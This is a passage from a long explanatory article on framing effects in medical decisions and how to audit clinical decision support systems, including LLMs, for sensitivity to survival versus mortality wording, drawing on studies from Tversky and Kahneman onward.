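# Framing effects in clinical decision support systems and how to audit for them

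## What framing effects are and where they enter clinical decision support

A surgeon can say that 90 of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 of 100 die. Both statements report the same result, but a physician might recommend the operation after hearing the first and hesitate after hearing the second. This is a framing effect, a change in choice or advice caused by wording alone. Researchers also call survival wording a gain frame and mortality wording a loss frame.

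Psychologists have studied framing effects in people since the early 1980s. These effects now also matter to buyers and makers of clinical decision support systems, the software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. Some of these systems contain a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that answers in text. Older software could frame a result for the clinician. An LLM can do that too, and its own advice can change when someone words the same case differently.

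### Three types of framing effect

Early experiments gave mixed results on whether positive or negative wording had more influence. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) traced this to researchers using "framing" for different things and separated three types. Risky-choice framing affects how willing people are to take a risk. Attribute framing affects how people rate one feature of something, such as a drug's success rate. Goal framing affects how persuasive a message is.

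In *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2013) tested each type with a medical case on 500 male undergraduates, each of whom answered a single question. For attribute framing, students rated a drug after reading either that 70 of 100 patients got better after taking it or that 30 of 100 did not. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 6 (very good), the mean rating was 4.36 with the positive wording and 3.26 with the negative. For goal framing, a doctor told a bacon lover either that giving up bacon would lower the risk of heart disease or that continuing to eat it would raise the risk. On a scale from 1 ("surely stop eating") to 6 ("surely continue"), the mean was 2.56 after the promise of benefit and 2.10 after the warning, so the warning worked a little better. For risky-choice framing, the team adapted a famous problem about an epidemic to a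 hospital with 600 critically ill patients.

*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) finds strong and consistent evidence for risky-choice framing and a smaller, mostly positive literature on attribute framing. It finds little sign of a reliable goal-framing effect, because most meta-analyses of goal framing report effects close to zero.

### The 1981 disease problem and prospect theory

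In the epidemic problem, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), students imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programs. One group of 152 students read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose A, the certain option. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, the certain option.

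Programs A and C are the same program, and so are B and D. Changing "saved" to "die" cut the share who chose certainty by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Later experiments have mostly found a smaller effect. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 similar studies, in which 63% of people chose the certain option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording, a difference of 22 points.

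Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky had published two years earlier, explains the reversal. It holds that people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which the wording can set. People who read "200 people will be saved" tend to compare the outcome with everyone dying, so they see each survivor as a gain. People who read "400 people will die" tend to compare it with everyone living, so they see each death as a loss. Each additional life saved or lost adds less to the perceived gain or loss than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, and losing 400 for certain feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600.

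A standard version of the theory values a gain of size *x* at *x* to the power 0.88, and a loss of the same size at −2.25 times that amount. With unadjusted probabilities (the full theory adjusts them), the certain gain of 200 lives scores about 106 and the gamble about 93. The certain loss of 400 lives scores about −438 and the gamble about −418, so the gamble now scores higher.

The factor of 2.25 means that losses weigh more than gains. In the disease problem, it multiplies both loss options equally, so the choice between them depends on the flattening of the curve. The extra weight of losses matters more when a clinician compares treatments. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a difference between two options carries more weight when it is seen as a disadvantage of one than as an advantage of the other. Three extra deaths per 100 patients on drug B will seem a stronger reason to choose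 drug A than three extra survivors per 100 patients on drug A.

The theory applies only to choices between options that differ in risk, so it cannot explain why a drug looks better when 70 of 100 patients are said to improve than when 30 are said not to. Most researchers favor a simpler account of attribute framing, in which a positive label brings positive associations to mind.

The type of framing also affects which way an answer should move. Survival wording should make an operation more attractive when a case describes only that operation, but it should push people toward the safe treatment when the alternative is a gamble. Many clinical cases mix the two types. Peng and colleagues asked students to advise a relative with cancer, in a format like that of a 1982 study of lung cancer treatment. Surgery killed 50 of 100 patients at once but left 40 alive after five years, while radiation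 killed nobody during treatment but left 20 alive after five years. Survival wording moved the students toward surgery, the option with the immediate danger, which is the opposite of the pattern in the disease problem. An auditor should therefore look for a shift in either direction.

### One risk reduction, three figures

The choice of statistic can frame a result, just as the choice between survival and mortality can. For example, if a drug lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack from 4% to 3%, three common measures can describe the change.

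| Measure | Calculation | Result | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | (4% − 3%) ÷ 4% | 25% | "Cuts the risk by a quarter" |
| Absolute risk reduction | 4% − 3% | 1 percentage point | "Prevents one heart attack per 100 patients" |
| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ 0.01 | 100 | "100 patients must take it for one to benefit" |

Carling and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, cite systematic reviews in which people who saw the relative reduction perceived a larger benefit, and more often chose treatment, than people who saw the absolute reduction or the number needed to treat. In an example from the review *What do we know about communicating risk?*, patients with high blood pressure rarely refused a drug when they saw the relative reduction, but 23% refused after seeing the absolute reduction and 32%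 after seeing the number needed to treat. Health professionals also respond more strongly to relative figures.

Not all of this is framing in the strict sense, because a relative figure alone omits the starting risk. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, show that a fall from 80% to 64% and a fall from 5% to 4% are both relative reductions of 20%. The first spares 16 patients in 100 and the second spares one. Readers who see only "20%" cannot tell which reduction it describes, and may reasonably answer differently once they see the absolute figure. The three measures are equivalent only when the starting risk is given, so a fair test has to include it in every version.

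Published research often reports an effect in only relative or only absolute terms. Stang and Rothman (2023), in *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021*, searched 385,867 trial abstracts by computer. Among abstracts from 2015 to 2021 that gave an effect measure for a yes-or-no outcome such as death or relapse, 2.7% gave both a relative and an absolute measure, although the main reporting guideline for trials has recommended both since 2010.

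### Three kinds of decision support

*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton et al., 2020) describes traditional decision support as matching a patient's characteristics to a computerized store of medical knowledge and presenting the clinician with an assessment or recommendation. Many such systems use fixed rules. For example, a prescribing program might raise an alert whenever a patient's kidney function falls below a set value. Other systems use a risk model trained on past patients' records, which returns a probability, such as a 4% chance of death within 30 days.

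Neither of these can react to the wording of a number, because the rule or the model receives only a value such as 0.04, without any survival or mortality wording. This holds only when the inputs are numbers or coded fields. If another program first extracts them from free text, wording can affect the extraction. Wording can also affect the clinician, who may respond differently to the same output depending on whether the screen shows "4% risk of death" or "96% chance of survival".

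LLMs work on the text itself, and much of their appeal is that they can process clinical notes that rule-based systems cannot use, as the review *A roadmap for medical large language models* (2026) explains. They are already used in clinics, and *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) evaluates one that ran inside the medical records of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2024. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025) tests LLMs as an alternative to rule-based alerts for finding prescribing errors. A hospital that replaces its rule-based alerts with an LLM may gain flexibility, but its alerts also become sensitive to wording in a way the old ones were not.

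Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, show how large that sensitivity can be. They gave six LLMs a version of the disease problem and three similar scenarios about money, equipment and land, each in gain and loss wording. With no further information, the models picked the safe option in 83% to 100% of runs under gain wording. Under loss wording, that share fell in every model, by 27 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79 in Llama 4 Maverick. Because the researchers asked for an immediate answer to a stylized gamble, the result shows that wording can change an LLM's choices, but not how much it would change treatment advice.

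### The path from source text to clinician

Wording can enter at several points between the medical literature and the clinician's decision, and the points differ by type of system.

| Point on the path | Fixed rules | Numerical risk model | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text, such as a trial report | Only through the people who write the rules | Only through the people who build the model | Yes, when the LLM processes the text |
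| User's question or case description | No, if the input is coded | No, if the input is numerical | Yes |
| Inside the system | No | Only if another component turns the number into text | Yes, through instructions and rewriting steps |
| Displayed advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clinician's notes and follow-up questions | No, if the input is coded | No, if the input is numerical | Yes, as new input |

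Framing can enter through the source literature, because trial authors often describe disappointing results in hopeful language, a practice known as spin. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 LLMs 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcomes, along with versions that earlier researchers had rewritten without spin, and asked them to rate the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. Human experts in the earlier study had rated the treatment 0.71 points higher after reading the spun version, and every LLM showed a larger gap. The LLMs also carried the spin into plain-language summaries they wrote. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The rewriting could also add results that the original abstract had left out, such as death rates, so the experiment tests selective emphasis as well as wording.

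The user's question is the next place framing can enter. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLMs on the same trial abstracts with a positive or a negative question, such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" Another LLM then classified the conclusion of each answer. Two answers to the identical positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, while answers to opposite questions agreed 72.0% of the time. Most of the inconsistency thus appeared even when the wording stayed the same, and changing the wording added about four points. The gap grew to almost eight points in longer conversations where the simulated patient kept pressing one view. The experiment fixed the documents in advance. In a product that searches for documents itself, the wording of the question can also influence which evidence the LLM receives.

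Inside the system, a developer's standing instructions can favor one wording, for example by asking the LLM to list each treatment's mortality. Framing can also enter when a system combines an LLM with a numerical model. *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk* (Yeh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies LLMs that turn a numerical model's risk estimates into written support for clinicians in critical care. Wording does not affect the numerical model's estimate, but the LLM frames that estimate when it puts it into a sentence.

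The display then determines which statistic the clinician sees, whether it counts survivors or deaths, and which figure comes first. Advice that reaches the screen can shape care. In the Kenyan evaluation, physicians who reviewed 1,469 records found actively harmful LLM recommendations in 115 patient encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final documentation. The evaluation did not examine framing, but it shows that a system's output can enter the patient's record. An LLM that later summarizes the record will have the first system's wording in its input.

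## How wording changes physicians' treatment choices

In most experiments, the wording of a survival rate affects doctors about as much as it affects patients, despite doctors' years of training in interpreting medical evidence. But these experiments mostly use hypothetical patients described on paper, and studies closer to real treatment decisions have found weaker effects or none. An auditor comparing an AI system with a physician needs to know which kind of evidence the comparison uses.

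### The 1982 lung cancer experiment

In the 1970s, surgery for lung cancer could offer better five-year survival than radiation, but some patients died from the operation. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978), in *Fallacy of the five-year survival in lung cancer*, interviewed patients with operable tumors and found them quite averse to risking immediate death. When the team combined these attitudes with the survival data, radiation appeared better for several of the patients. The right treatment depended partly on what a patient valued, so wording could influence the choice.

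McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky then studied the choice experimentally in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 238 outpatients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reprints the figures that many of the participants saw.

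| Alive out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 |
| At one year | 68 | 77 |
| At five years | 34 | 22 |

The mortality version presented the same results as numbers of deaths, with 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Of the 247 people who read the survival version, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality version. The share choosing surgery therefore fell from 82% to 56%, a net shift of 26 percentage points (the share under survival wording minus the share under mortality wording).

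These 583 people were about half of the 1,153 participants. The experiment also varied whether participants knew the names of the treatments, and whether they saw life expectancies or the chances of being alive or dead at each date. In all three groups, surgery was more attractive under survival wording. It was also more attractive when participants knew which treatment was surgery, so they were using beliefs about the treatments that were not in the figures.

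Many retellings give a different pair of numbers for the physicians. *Puzzle*, an online statistics exercise, has 84% choosing surgery under survival wording and 50% under mortality wording. It describes the participants as surgeons who learned only the result at one month, but the original sample consisted of physicians in general, and the original case also gave results at one and five years. The percentages are plausible, since they imply a net shift of 34 points and Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect was no smaller in experienced physicians than in patients. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, give another pair for the 1982 participants as a whole, 75% and 58%, probably because they average over more versions of the experiment. The safest figures for a human benchmark are 82% and 56%, because Tversky and Kahneman publish them with the exact wording and the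 group sizes.

Even the physicians' figures would be an imperfect benchmark for a clinical decision support system, because the physicians said what they would want as patients, while the system advises on someone else's care.

### Why operative deaths weigh more than operative survivors

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the shift mainly to the first line of the table. With radiation, 10 fewer patients in 100 die during treatment. This advantage seems larger when described as a fall in deaths from 10 to 0 than as a rise in survivors from 90 to 100.

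The prospect theory curve from the disease problem also gives a rough estimate of the size of this difference. The curve flattens as numbers grow, so a gap of 10 seems larger between 0 and 10 than between 90 and 100. Applying the curve to each line of the table gives the following perceived differences.

| Time | Treatment with the advantage | Survival wording | Mortality wording |
|---|---|---|---|
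| After treatment | Radiation | 5.1 (100 v 90 live) | 7.6 (0 v 10 die) |
| At one year | Radiation | 4.7 (77 v 68 live) | 5.3 (23 v 32 die) |
| At five years | Surgery | 7.1 (34 v 22 live) | 6.3 (66 v 78 die) |

Mortality wording enlarges both of radiation's advantages and shrinks surgery's only advantage. As in the disease problem, the extra weight of losses would not change the balance between the options. The calculation gives only the direction of the shift, because its size also depends on how much a person cares about surviving treatment compared with being alive in five years.

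Some of the shift may come from misreading. Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students, including 50 in medicine, and found a larger effect. The effect disappeared when they listed the deaths in a different number format.

### What later experiments found

A review of experiments available in 2003 included 40 from 37 articles, and 24 of the experiments concerned treatment. People preferred surgery to other treatments 1.51 times as often under survival wording as under mortality wording (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64). At that ratio, if 50 in 100 people chose surgery under mortality wording, about 75 would choose it under survival wording. The 1982 figures give a similar ratio of 1.46 (82% divided by 56%).

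The pooled figure is limited as an estimate for physicians because it comes from research on decisions that patients face, and because the reviewers found the effect less convincing when they looked only at good-quality studies and studies of actual decisions. The effect was also less clear for immunization and health behavior than for treatment. Van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, later reviewed 28 studies of cancer patients and of healthy people who answered as if they had cancer. They too concluded that framing affects treatment choice, but they could not estimate the size of the effect because the studies' methods differed so much.

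There is less evidence on physicians alone. A 1999 review found only twelve articles on randomized trials of framing in doctors, and only four of those compared gain wording with loss wording. In simple cases, doctors viewed a treatment most favorably when its results were presented as gains. The trials had many methodological flaws, and the reviewers thought other influences on a doctor's decision could weaken or even cancel the effect. They listed the risk of causing harm, existing opinions about the treatment, the type of decision, the size of the benefit, clinical experience and cost.

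Aylmore, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, found 21 studies of surgeons' biases, three of which reported framing effects. One surveyed 196 orthopedic surgeons and found a measurable framing effect in short written surgical cases. In another, breast surgeons changed their preferred type of reconstruction or implant when the description of the procedure changed from positive to negative. The third included neurosurgeons, who became more likely to prioritize one clinically distinctive patient over two similar ones. That result concerns how a case groups patients, so it has little bearing on wording about survival and mortality.

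All three were surveys, and Aylmore and colleagues rate the evidence across the whole review as low quality. The surveys show that framing can affect specialists working in their own field, but each used different cases, so they cannot show whether one specialty is more susceptible than another.

### Doctors and patients reading the same trial result

Perneger and Agoritsas compared doctors with patients in 2011. Their postal survey covered 1,431 doctors in Geneva (56% response rate) and 1,121 recent hospital patients (65%), according to I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients*. Each person read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of an imaginary trial comparing a new drug with an old one, then judged whether the new drug was more effective.

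| Description of the result | Doctors rating the new drug more effective | Patients rating the new drug more effective |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute survival (96% v 94%) | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Absolute mortality (4% v 6%) | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Relative mortality reduction (by a third) | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three together | 69.8% | 71.2% |

No difference between doctors and patients was statistically significant. The researchers had expected doctors to work out the death rate when shown only the survival rate, and to be less impressed by a relative reduction given without absolute figures.

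Mortality wording raised the doctors' favorable ratings of the new drug by 16.5 points in this study, but it made surgery look worse in the lung cancer study. The results are consistent because in both cases mortality wording favored the option with fewer deaths, and the numbers being compared were small (4 against 6 for the drug, and 0 against 10 for radiation). The expected direction of the framing effect therefore depends on the figures in the case.

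The response to the relative reduction was the most extreme, but it is only partly a framing effect, because that description left out the starting risk. Comparing "96% versus 94% alive" with "4% versus 6% dead" isolates the effect of framing better, because either pair can be calculated from the other.

Perneger and Agoritsas recommended giving absolute and relative figures together. They used the answers of people who saw all three descriptions as the standard. Compared with that group, people who saw only survival figures had less than half the odds of giving a favorable rating (odds ratio 0.45), and those who saw only the relative reduction had 4.40 times the odds. Mortality figures alone made no significant difference. The standard is sensible because the combined group had the most information, but it is not an independent measure of the right answer. Two of the three figures in the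 combined description were death figures, which may partly explain why its results resembled those for mortality wording.

In 1992, *Absolutely relative* by Forrow, Taylor and Arnold and *Measured enthusiasm* by Naylor, Chen and Strauss reported experiments in which doctors responded more favorably to a treatment when its benefit was described with a relative figure. By 1999, seven articles had compared how doctors respond to relative reductions with how they respond to absolute reductions or the number needed to treat. In simple cases, doctors responded most favorably to the relative figure.

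A larger review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses the evidence for health care interventions, supports the comparison between doctors and patients. *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* reports no differences between health professionals and consumers. The review covered 35 studies of patients, physicians and medical students, according to *Communicating health risks can be tricky* (O'Reilly, 2011). The reviewers also argue against relative figures for a reason that doesn't depend on any experiment, because nobody can fairly compare a treatment's benefits with its harms without absolute values.

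### What happens when readers see both wordings

In experiments, giving both the survival and mortality figures does not consistently produce answers between those produced by each figure alone.

Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, used the lung cancer figures without naming the disease or the treatments. When patients saw both survival and mortality at one month, one year and five years, they preferred the option that people tend to choose after seeing mortality alone, which was radiation in the 1982 study. Giving both measures at six points in time shifted patients' preference to the option that survival wording favors, and physicians preferred that option too.

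Other studies have found that a two-sided statement, which gives both survival and mortality information, works more like survival wording than mortality wording. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, who showed people survival curves, mortality curves or both. The group that saw only mortality curves was less inclined toward preventive surgery than the other two. In the paper's own experiment with medical students, choices did not differ significantly between survival wording and a two-sided version, but mortality wording alone produced a stronger preference for radiation.

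Two-sided statements had effects similar to mortality wording in Mazur and Hickam's shorter format and in the Geneva survey, and to survival wording in the other two experiments. They are still practical because every reader gets the same information and no one has to calculate the missing half. But an auditor can't treat a two-sided statement as a neutral baseline for measuring the other versions, and its effect may change with the number of dates or the way the figures are displayed.

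### Experience and the type of patient

Experience did not protect the physicians in the 1982 study from framing effects, but a later experiment suggests that it sometimes can. For the doctoral dissertation *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski gave 190 physicians and 145 psychology students a version of the lung cancer case that combined survival or mortality chances with life expectancies. The framing effect was significant among the students but not among the physicians. The physicians' answers also differed from those of every group in the original study. Experience was one factor that mattered, and its influence varied with the time a physician spent with outpatients and with continuing education.

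The richer data cannot be the whole explanation, because the students saw them too. Physicians may have been better able to use the life expectancies, or may have relied more on what they already knew about lung cancer. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities. It also does not show that experience protects doctors from framing effects when they see only survival or mortality rates, as they did in the Geneva survey.

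In another of Roswarski's cases, physicians showed a typical framing effect when the patients had hemophilia, but none when the patients were intravenous drug users. Under survival wording, the share of physicians who chose the risky option differed significantly between the two patient groups. The absence of a framing effect is not always a sign of good judgment. The physicians' views of the patients may have outweighed the wording, which could be a more serious problem. An audit that uses only one kind of patient could miss either effect.

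### Choosing for oneself and advising a patient

Peng, He and colleagues tested whether wording affects people's advice to a patient differently from their choices for themselves. They analyzed answers from 404 first-year medical students in China. Half imagined having cancer, and the others imagined advising a patient who had it. The treatments had the same outcomes as in the cancer case from Peng, Li and colleagues, with surgery more dangerous at first but better after five years. The students answered on a scale from 1 (confident in radiation) to 6 (confident in surgery).

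| Wording | Mean when choosing for oneself | Mean when advising a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 2.64 | 3.41 |
| Both | 2.56 | 3.03 |
| Mortality | 2.28 | 2.16 |

Changing the wording from survival to mortality significantly shifted the advice, by 1.25 points. It shifted personal choices by 0.36 points, and those choices did not differ significantly among the three wordings. If practicing doctors show the same pattern, studies that ask physicians to imagine being the patient may underestimate how much wording affects their recommendations.

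That conclusion calls for caution, partly because the participants were beginners, whom the researchers chose in part because their medical knowledge was close to that of patients. A significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in the other also do not prove that the two effects differ. That requires an interaction test of whether the effect of wording depends on whom the decision is for. Peng, He and colleagues report a p-value of 0.045 for this test but call the interaction significant in their summary and nonsignificant in their results. The experiment gives auditors a reason to include requests for advice about a patient in their test cases, but it does not settle how doctors' advice differs from their personal choices.

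### From written cases to real decisions

A written case removes much of what influences a real treatment decision. The doctor has no relationship with the patient, cannot ask a colleague or look up another source, and will not face the consequences of the choice. This makes the effect of wording easier to isolate and may also make it larger. None of the trials in the 1999 review of doctors examined actual practice, and the Cochrane reviewers also noted a lack of research on behavior.

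In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting studied how 100 patients and physicians decided on additional treatment for breast cancer. They expected patients to choose more aggressive, nonstandard treatment when physicians described the outcomes negatively. Framing was not significantly associated with the treatment chosen or with whether patients accepted the physician's recommendation.

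This null result is weaker evidence than it might seem. Siminoff and Fetting observed conversations instead of assigning the wording, and the physicians tended to frame outcomes in similar ways, which made any effect of wording harder to detect. Patients also heard a recommendation, which may have mattered more to them than how the outcomes were described. The study examined how physicians' wording affected the final treatment decision, so it doesn't show whether wording had already influenced the physicians' own recommendations.

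*Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* followed real patients in intensive care but measured predictions instead of treatment choices. Physicians and patients' representatives estimated either a patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay or the chance of dying. The researchers scored accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Residents scored 0.80 for survival and 0.82 for death, and senior physicians scored 0.85 and 0.79. The representatives scored 0.69 and 0.56, and their predictions of death were not reliably better than chance.

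The physicians' judgments therefore remained useful under both questions. This result does not rule out a framing effect, because the score depends only on how well someone ranks patients by risk. If asking about death made a doctor raise every patient's estimated risk in the same way, the ranking and the score would stay the same, even though the higher estimates might lead to different treatment.

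Interviews provide some evidence that clinicians encounter framing at work. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of decisions made before patients reach a hospital, cites a study by Marsden and colleagues in which 5 of 10 interviews contained examples of framing. The review also describes how the information in a patient handover can shape the receiving team's judgment. However, interviews cannot measure how often the wording changed a treatment.

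There is strong evidence that wording can change which treatment doctors choose or how they rate it in written cases, and that medical training alone does not reliably prevent this. It is uncertain how often wording changes the treatment of real patients and how much experience protects against it. An auditor can fairly compare an AI system with physicians who answered the same written case, but would need evidence from clinical practice to claim that the system is less susceptible than doctors are when treating patients.

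## When a changed answer is an error

Calling a framing effect an error assumes invariance, the principle that different descriptions of the same facts should lead to the same choice. A physician violates it if their recommendation changes when the same outcomes are given as mortality rates instead of survival rates. According to Tversky and Kahneman, invariance is so basic that theories of rational choice usually assume it without stating it. But readers sometimes have good reasons to respond to wording, and an auditor who overlooks those reasons will count sensible answers as errors.

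The case for invariance assumes that one treatment is best for a patient and that new wording adds nothing relevant. The same treatment is then best under both wordings, so anyone who recommends a different treatment under each must be wrong at least once. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that both assumptions often fail. Sometimes no option is best, and sometimes the wording itself conveys something relevant.

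McKenzie and colleagues also doubt that most people want to follow the principle. In two experiments by Frisch (1993), 69% and 47% of the people who had shown a framing effect in the disease problem agreed afterward that both versions should get the same answer. McKenzie and colleagues asked their participants about a doctor who could say either that 80% of patients are cured or that 20% remain sick. Just over half thought a patient would benefit from letting the doctor's wording influence the decision.

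### Cases with no single best answer

People's values are often too imprecise to rank every pair of options. In the lung cancer problem, surgery causes 10 more deaths per 100 patients during treatment than radiation, but leaves 12 more patients alive after five years. Leaving aside the results at one year, suppose a patient gives each early death between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of each additional five-year survivor. The early deaths then count as between 10 and 15 against 12, which favors surgery at the low end and radiation at the high end. These values do not settle the choice, so a patient who picks surgery under one wording and radiation under the other has not chosen badly either time.

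When the evidence favors neither treatment, a changed answer is easier to defend in a patient than in software. A clinical decision support system advises many people, and if its advice depends on the wording, the way someone typed the case can determine who has surgery. The system should answer under both wordings that the choice depends on the patient's values. A changed recommendation in a close case is still a fault in the system, even if neither recommendation was bad for the patient who received it.

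### When the choice of words is a clue

People tend to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, and half full if it used to be empty. *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals* (McKenzie and Nelson, 2003) found that listeners use this habit to infer what the glass contained before. The same pattern held for medical treatments. Speakers were more likely to mention a treatment's mortality rate when it was higher than the comparison rate. Listeners were more likely to infer that an old treatment had saved fewer patients if they read that the new one had a 50% survival rate than if they read that it had a 50% mortality rate.

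Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, used these results to distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker chooses. "90% survive" and "10% die" are logically equivalent but may not be information equivalent.

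In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment in which participants rolled a die six times. The die had black and white sides. When each color came up three times, 83% of participants reported the number of black results if the die had only one black side, compared with 36% if it had five. People were more likely to mention black when it came up more often than they had expected.

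A surgeon's remark that "10% die" can therefore be evidence that 10% is worse than usual. Suppose a colleague who knows nothing about the operation starts by assuming a 50% chance that its death rate is worse than usual. Suppose also that surgeons use mortality wording 60% of the time when a rate is worse than usual and 30% of the time when it isn't, and survival wording otherwise. Mortality wording then raises the probability to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.30), or 67%, and survival wording lowers it to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.70), or 36%. These percentages are invented, but whenever surgeons use mortality wording more often for worse-than-usual rates, the colleague has a reason to be more cautious after hearing it.

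This reason no longer applies if the colleague already knows the usual rate. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people rated a basketball player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. People who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect, presumably because they knew how well a typical player shoots. In a medical case, the same people were as susceptible to framing as everyone else.

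More recent evidence from outside medicine also suggests that some framing effects come from skilled reading. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (*How syntax promotes stereotypes*, 2026) studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which imply that boys set the standard. The people best at detecting this kind of implied meaning were more likely to rate the group named second as more skilled.

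Information leakage better explains how people rate one treatment than how they choose between two. In the lung cancer problem, the same wording describes both treatments, so a hint that deaths are unusually common would apply to both. McKenzie and colleagues know of no study showing that describing both options as losses gives a listener a good reason to prefer one of them.

Whether this objection excuses a system's changed answer depends on the source of the wording. A hospital template that prints "operative mortality: 10%" uses mortality wording for every operation, whether the rate is high or low. In the calculation above, the 60% and the 30% both become 100%, so the probability stays at 50%. The template's wording therefore gives no clue that could justify a different answer. A colleague's note might give one, because a person chose to write about deaths.

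When an auditor assigns the wording at random, it carries no real clue about the rate. But the system sees only the text, which may look like a colleague's note, so it may still treat the wording as a clue. The auditor can address this by naming the source of the figure and stating the usual result in neutral words, such as "this hospital's results match the national average". If the system still changes its advice, it can't be making a reasonable guess about whether the rate is unusual.

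### Does "200 will be saved" mean "at least 200"?

In the disease problem, saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die only if "200" means exactly 200. Mandel (2014) proposed that many people understand it as a minimum. On that reading, the certain option saves 200 or more people when the wording is "200 will be saved", but 200 or fewer when it is "400 will die". Fisher (2020) explains in *Rationalising Framing Effects* that the certain option would then be a better prospect under gain wording, which could be why more people choose it.

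Mandel tested this by adding words to the certain option. In the experiment closest to the original, 58% chose the certain option under gain wording and 26% under loss wording. When Mandel changed the wording to "exactly 200" or "exactly 400", the figures were 59% and 43%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. In another experiment, Mandel asked people how they had understood the number. About 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The usual framing effect appeared among the "at least" readers, was absent among the "exactly" readers and reversed among the "at most" readers (Mandel and Kapler, 2018, *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*).

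Mandel had only about 38 people in each group, and the fall from a 32-point effect to a 16-point effect was not statistically significant. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect with the word "exactly". A colleague of theirs had also used "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Among 250 people over two years, 63% chose the certain option under gain wording and 25% chose it under loss wording.

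DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, removed the ambiguity differently, by stating what happened to everyone. The study used four scenarios and had 1,697 participants in the United States. With the standard descriptions, participants chose the gamble 23.8% of the time under gain wording and 47.5% under loss wording. When both options gave the number saved and the number lost, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%, so the effect fell from about 24 points to about 10. Ambiguity about the people left out of the standard descriptions cannot explain the remaining 10 points. It may not explain the whole reduction either, because stating both numbers also makes a description less purely positive or negative.

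Fisher adds that reading a number as a minimum makes the choice rational only if the number actually means "at least" in that context. Philosophers of language disagree about when it does.

This ambiguity is in the sentence itself, so it can affect software whether a figure comes from a template or a colleague. Clinical text also contains many real minimums and maximums, such as "survival above 90%" or "up to 10% die". The correct match for "at least 90 of 100 survive" is "at most 10 die", while "at least 10 die" describes a different and possibly worse result. Mandel and Kapler follow the earlier advice to state that the numbers are exact. A test case could do this by reporting that exactly 90 of 100 treated patients were alive after 30 days.

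### The reversed effect in the lung cancer problem

Researchers call the lung cancer result a reverse pattern because survival wording draws people toward the riskier treatment instead of the safer one. Macchi and Zulato (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2021) traced this reversal to how the original case lists deaths.

The 1982 mortality version lists the deaths after surgery as running totals (10, 32 and 66). The 32 includes the first 10, but readers usually expect each number to count only new deaths. If they add all three, they get 108 deaths among 100 patients, and the same mistake gives 101 deaths for radiation instead of 78. Surgery then seems to have more deaths than radiation after five years, when it has fewer. The survival version is harder to misread, because the 68 people alive at one year are clearly among the 90 who survived treatment.

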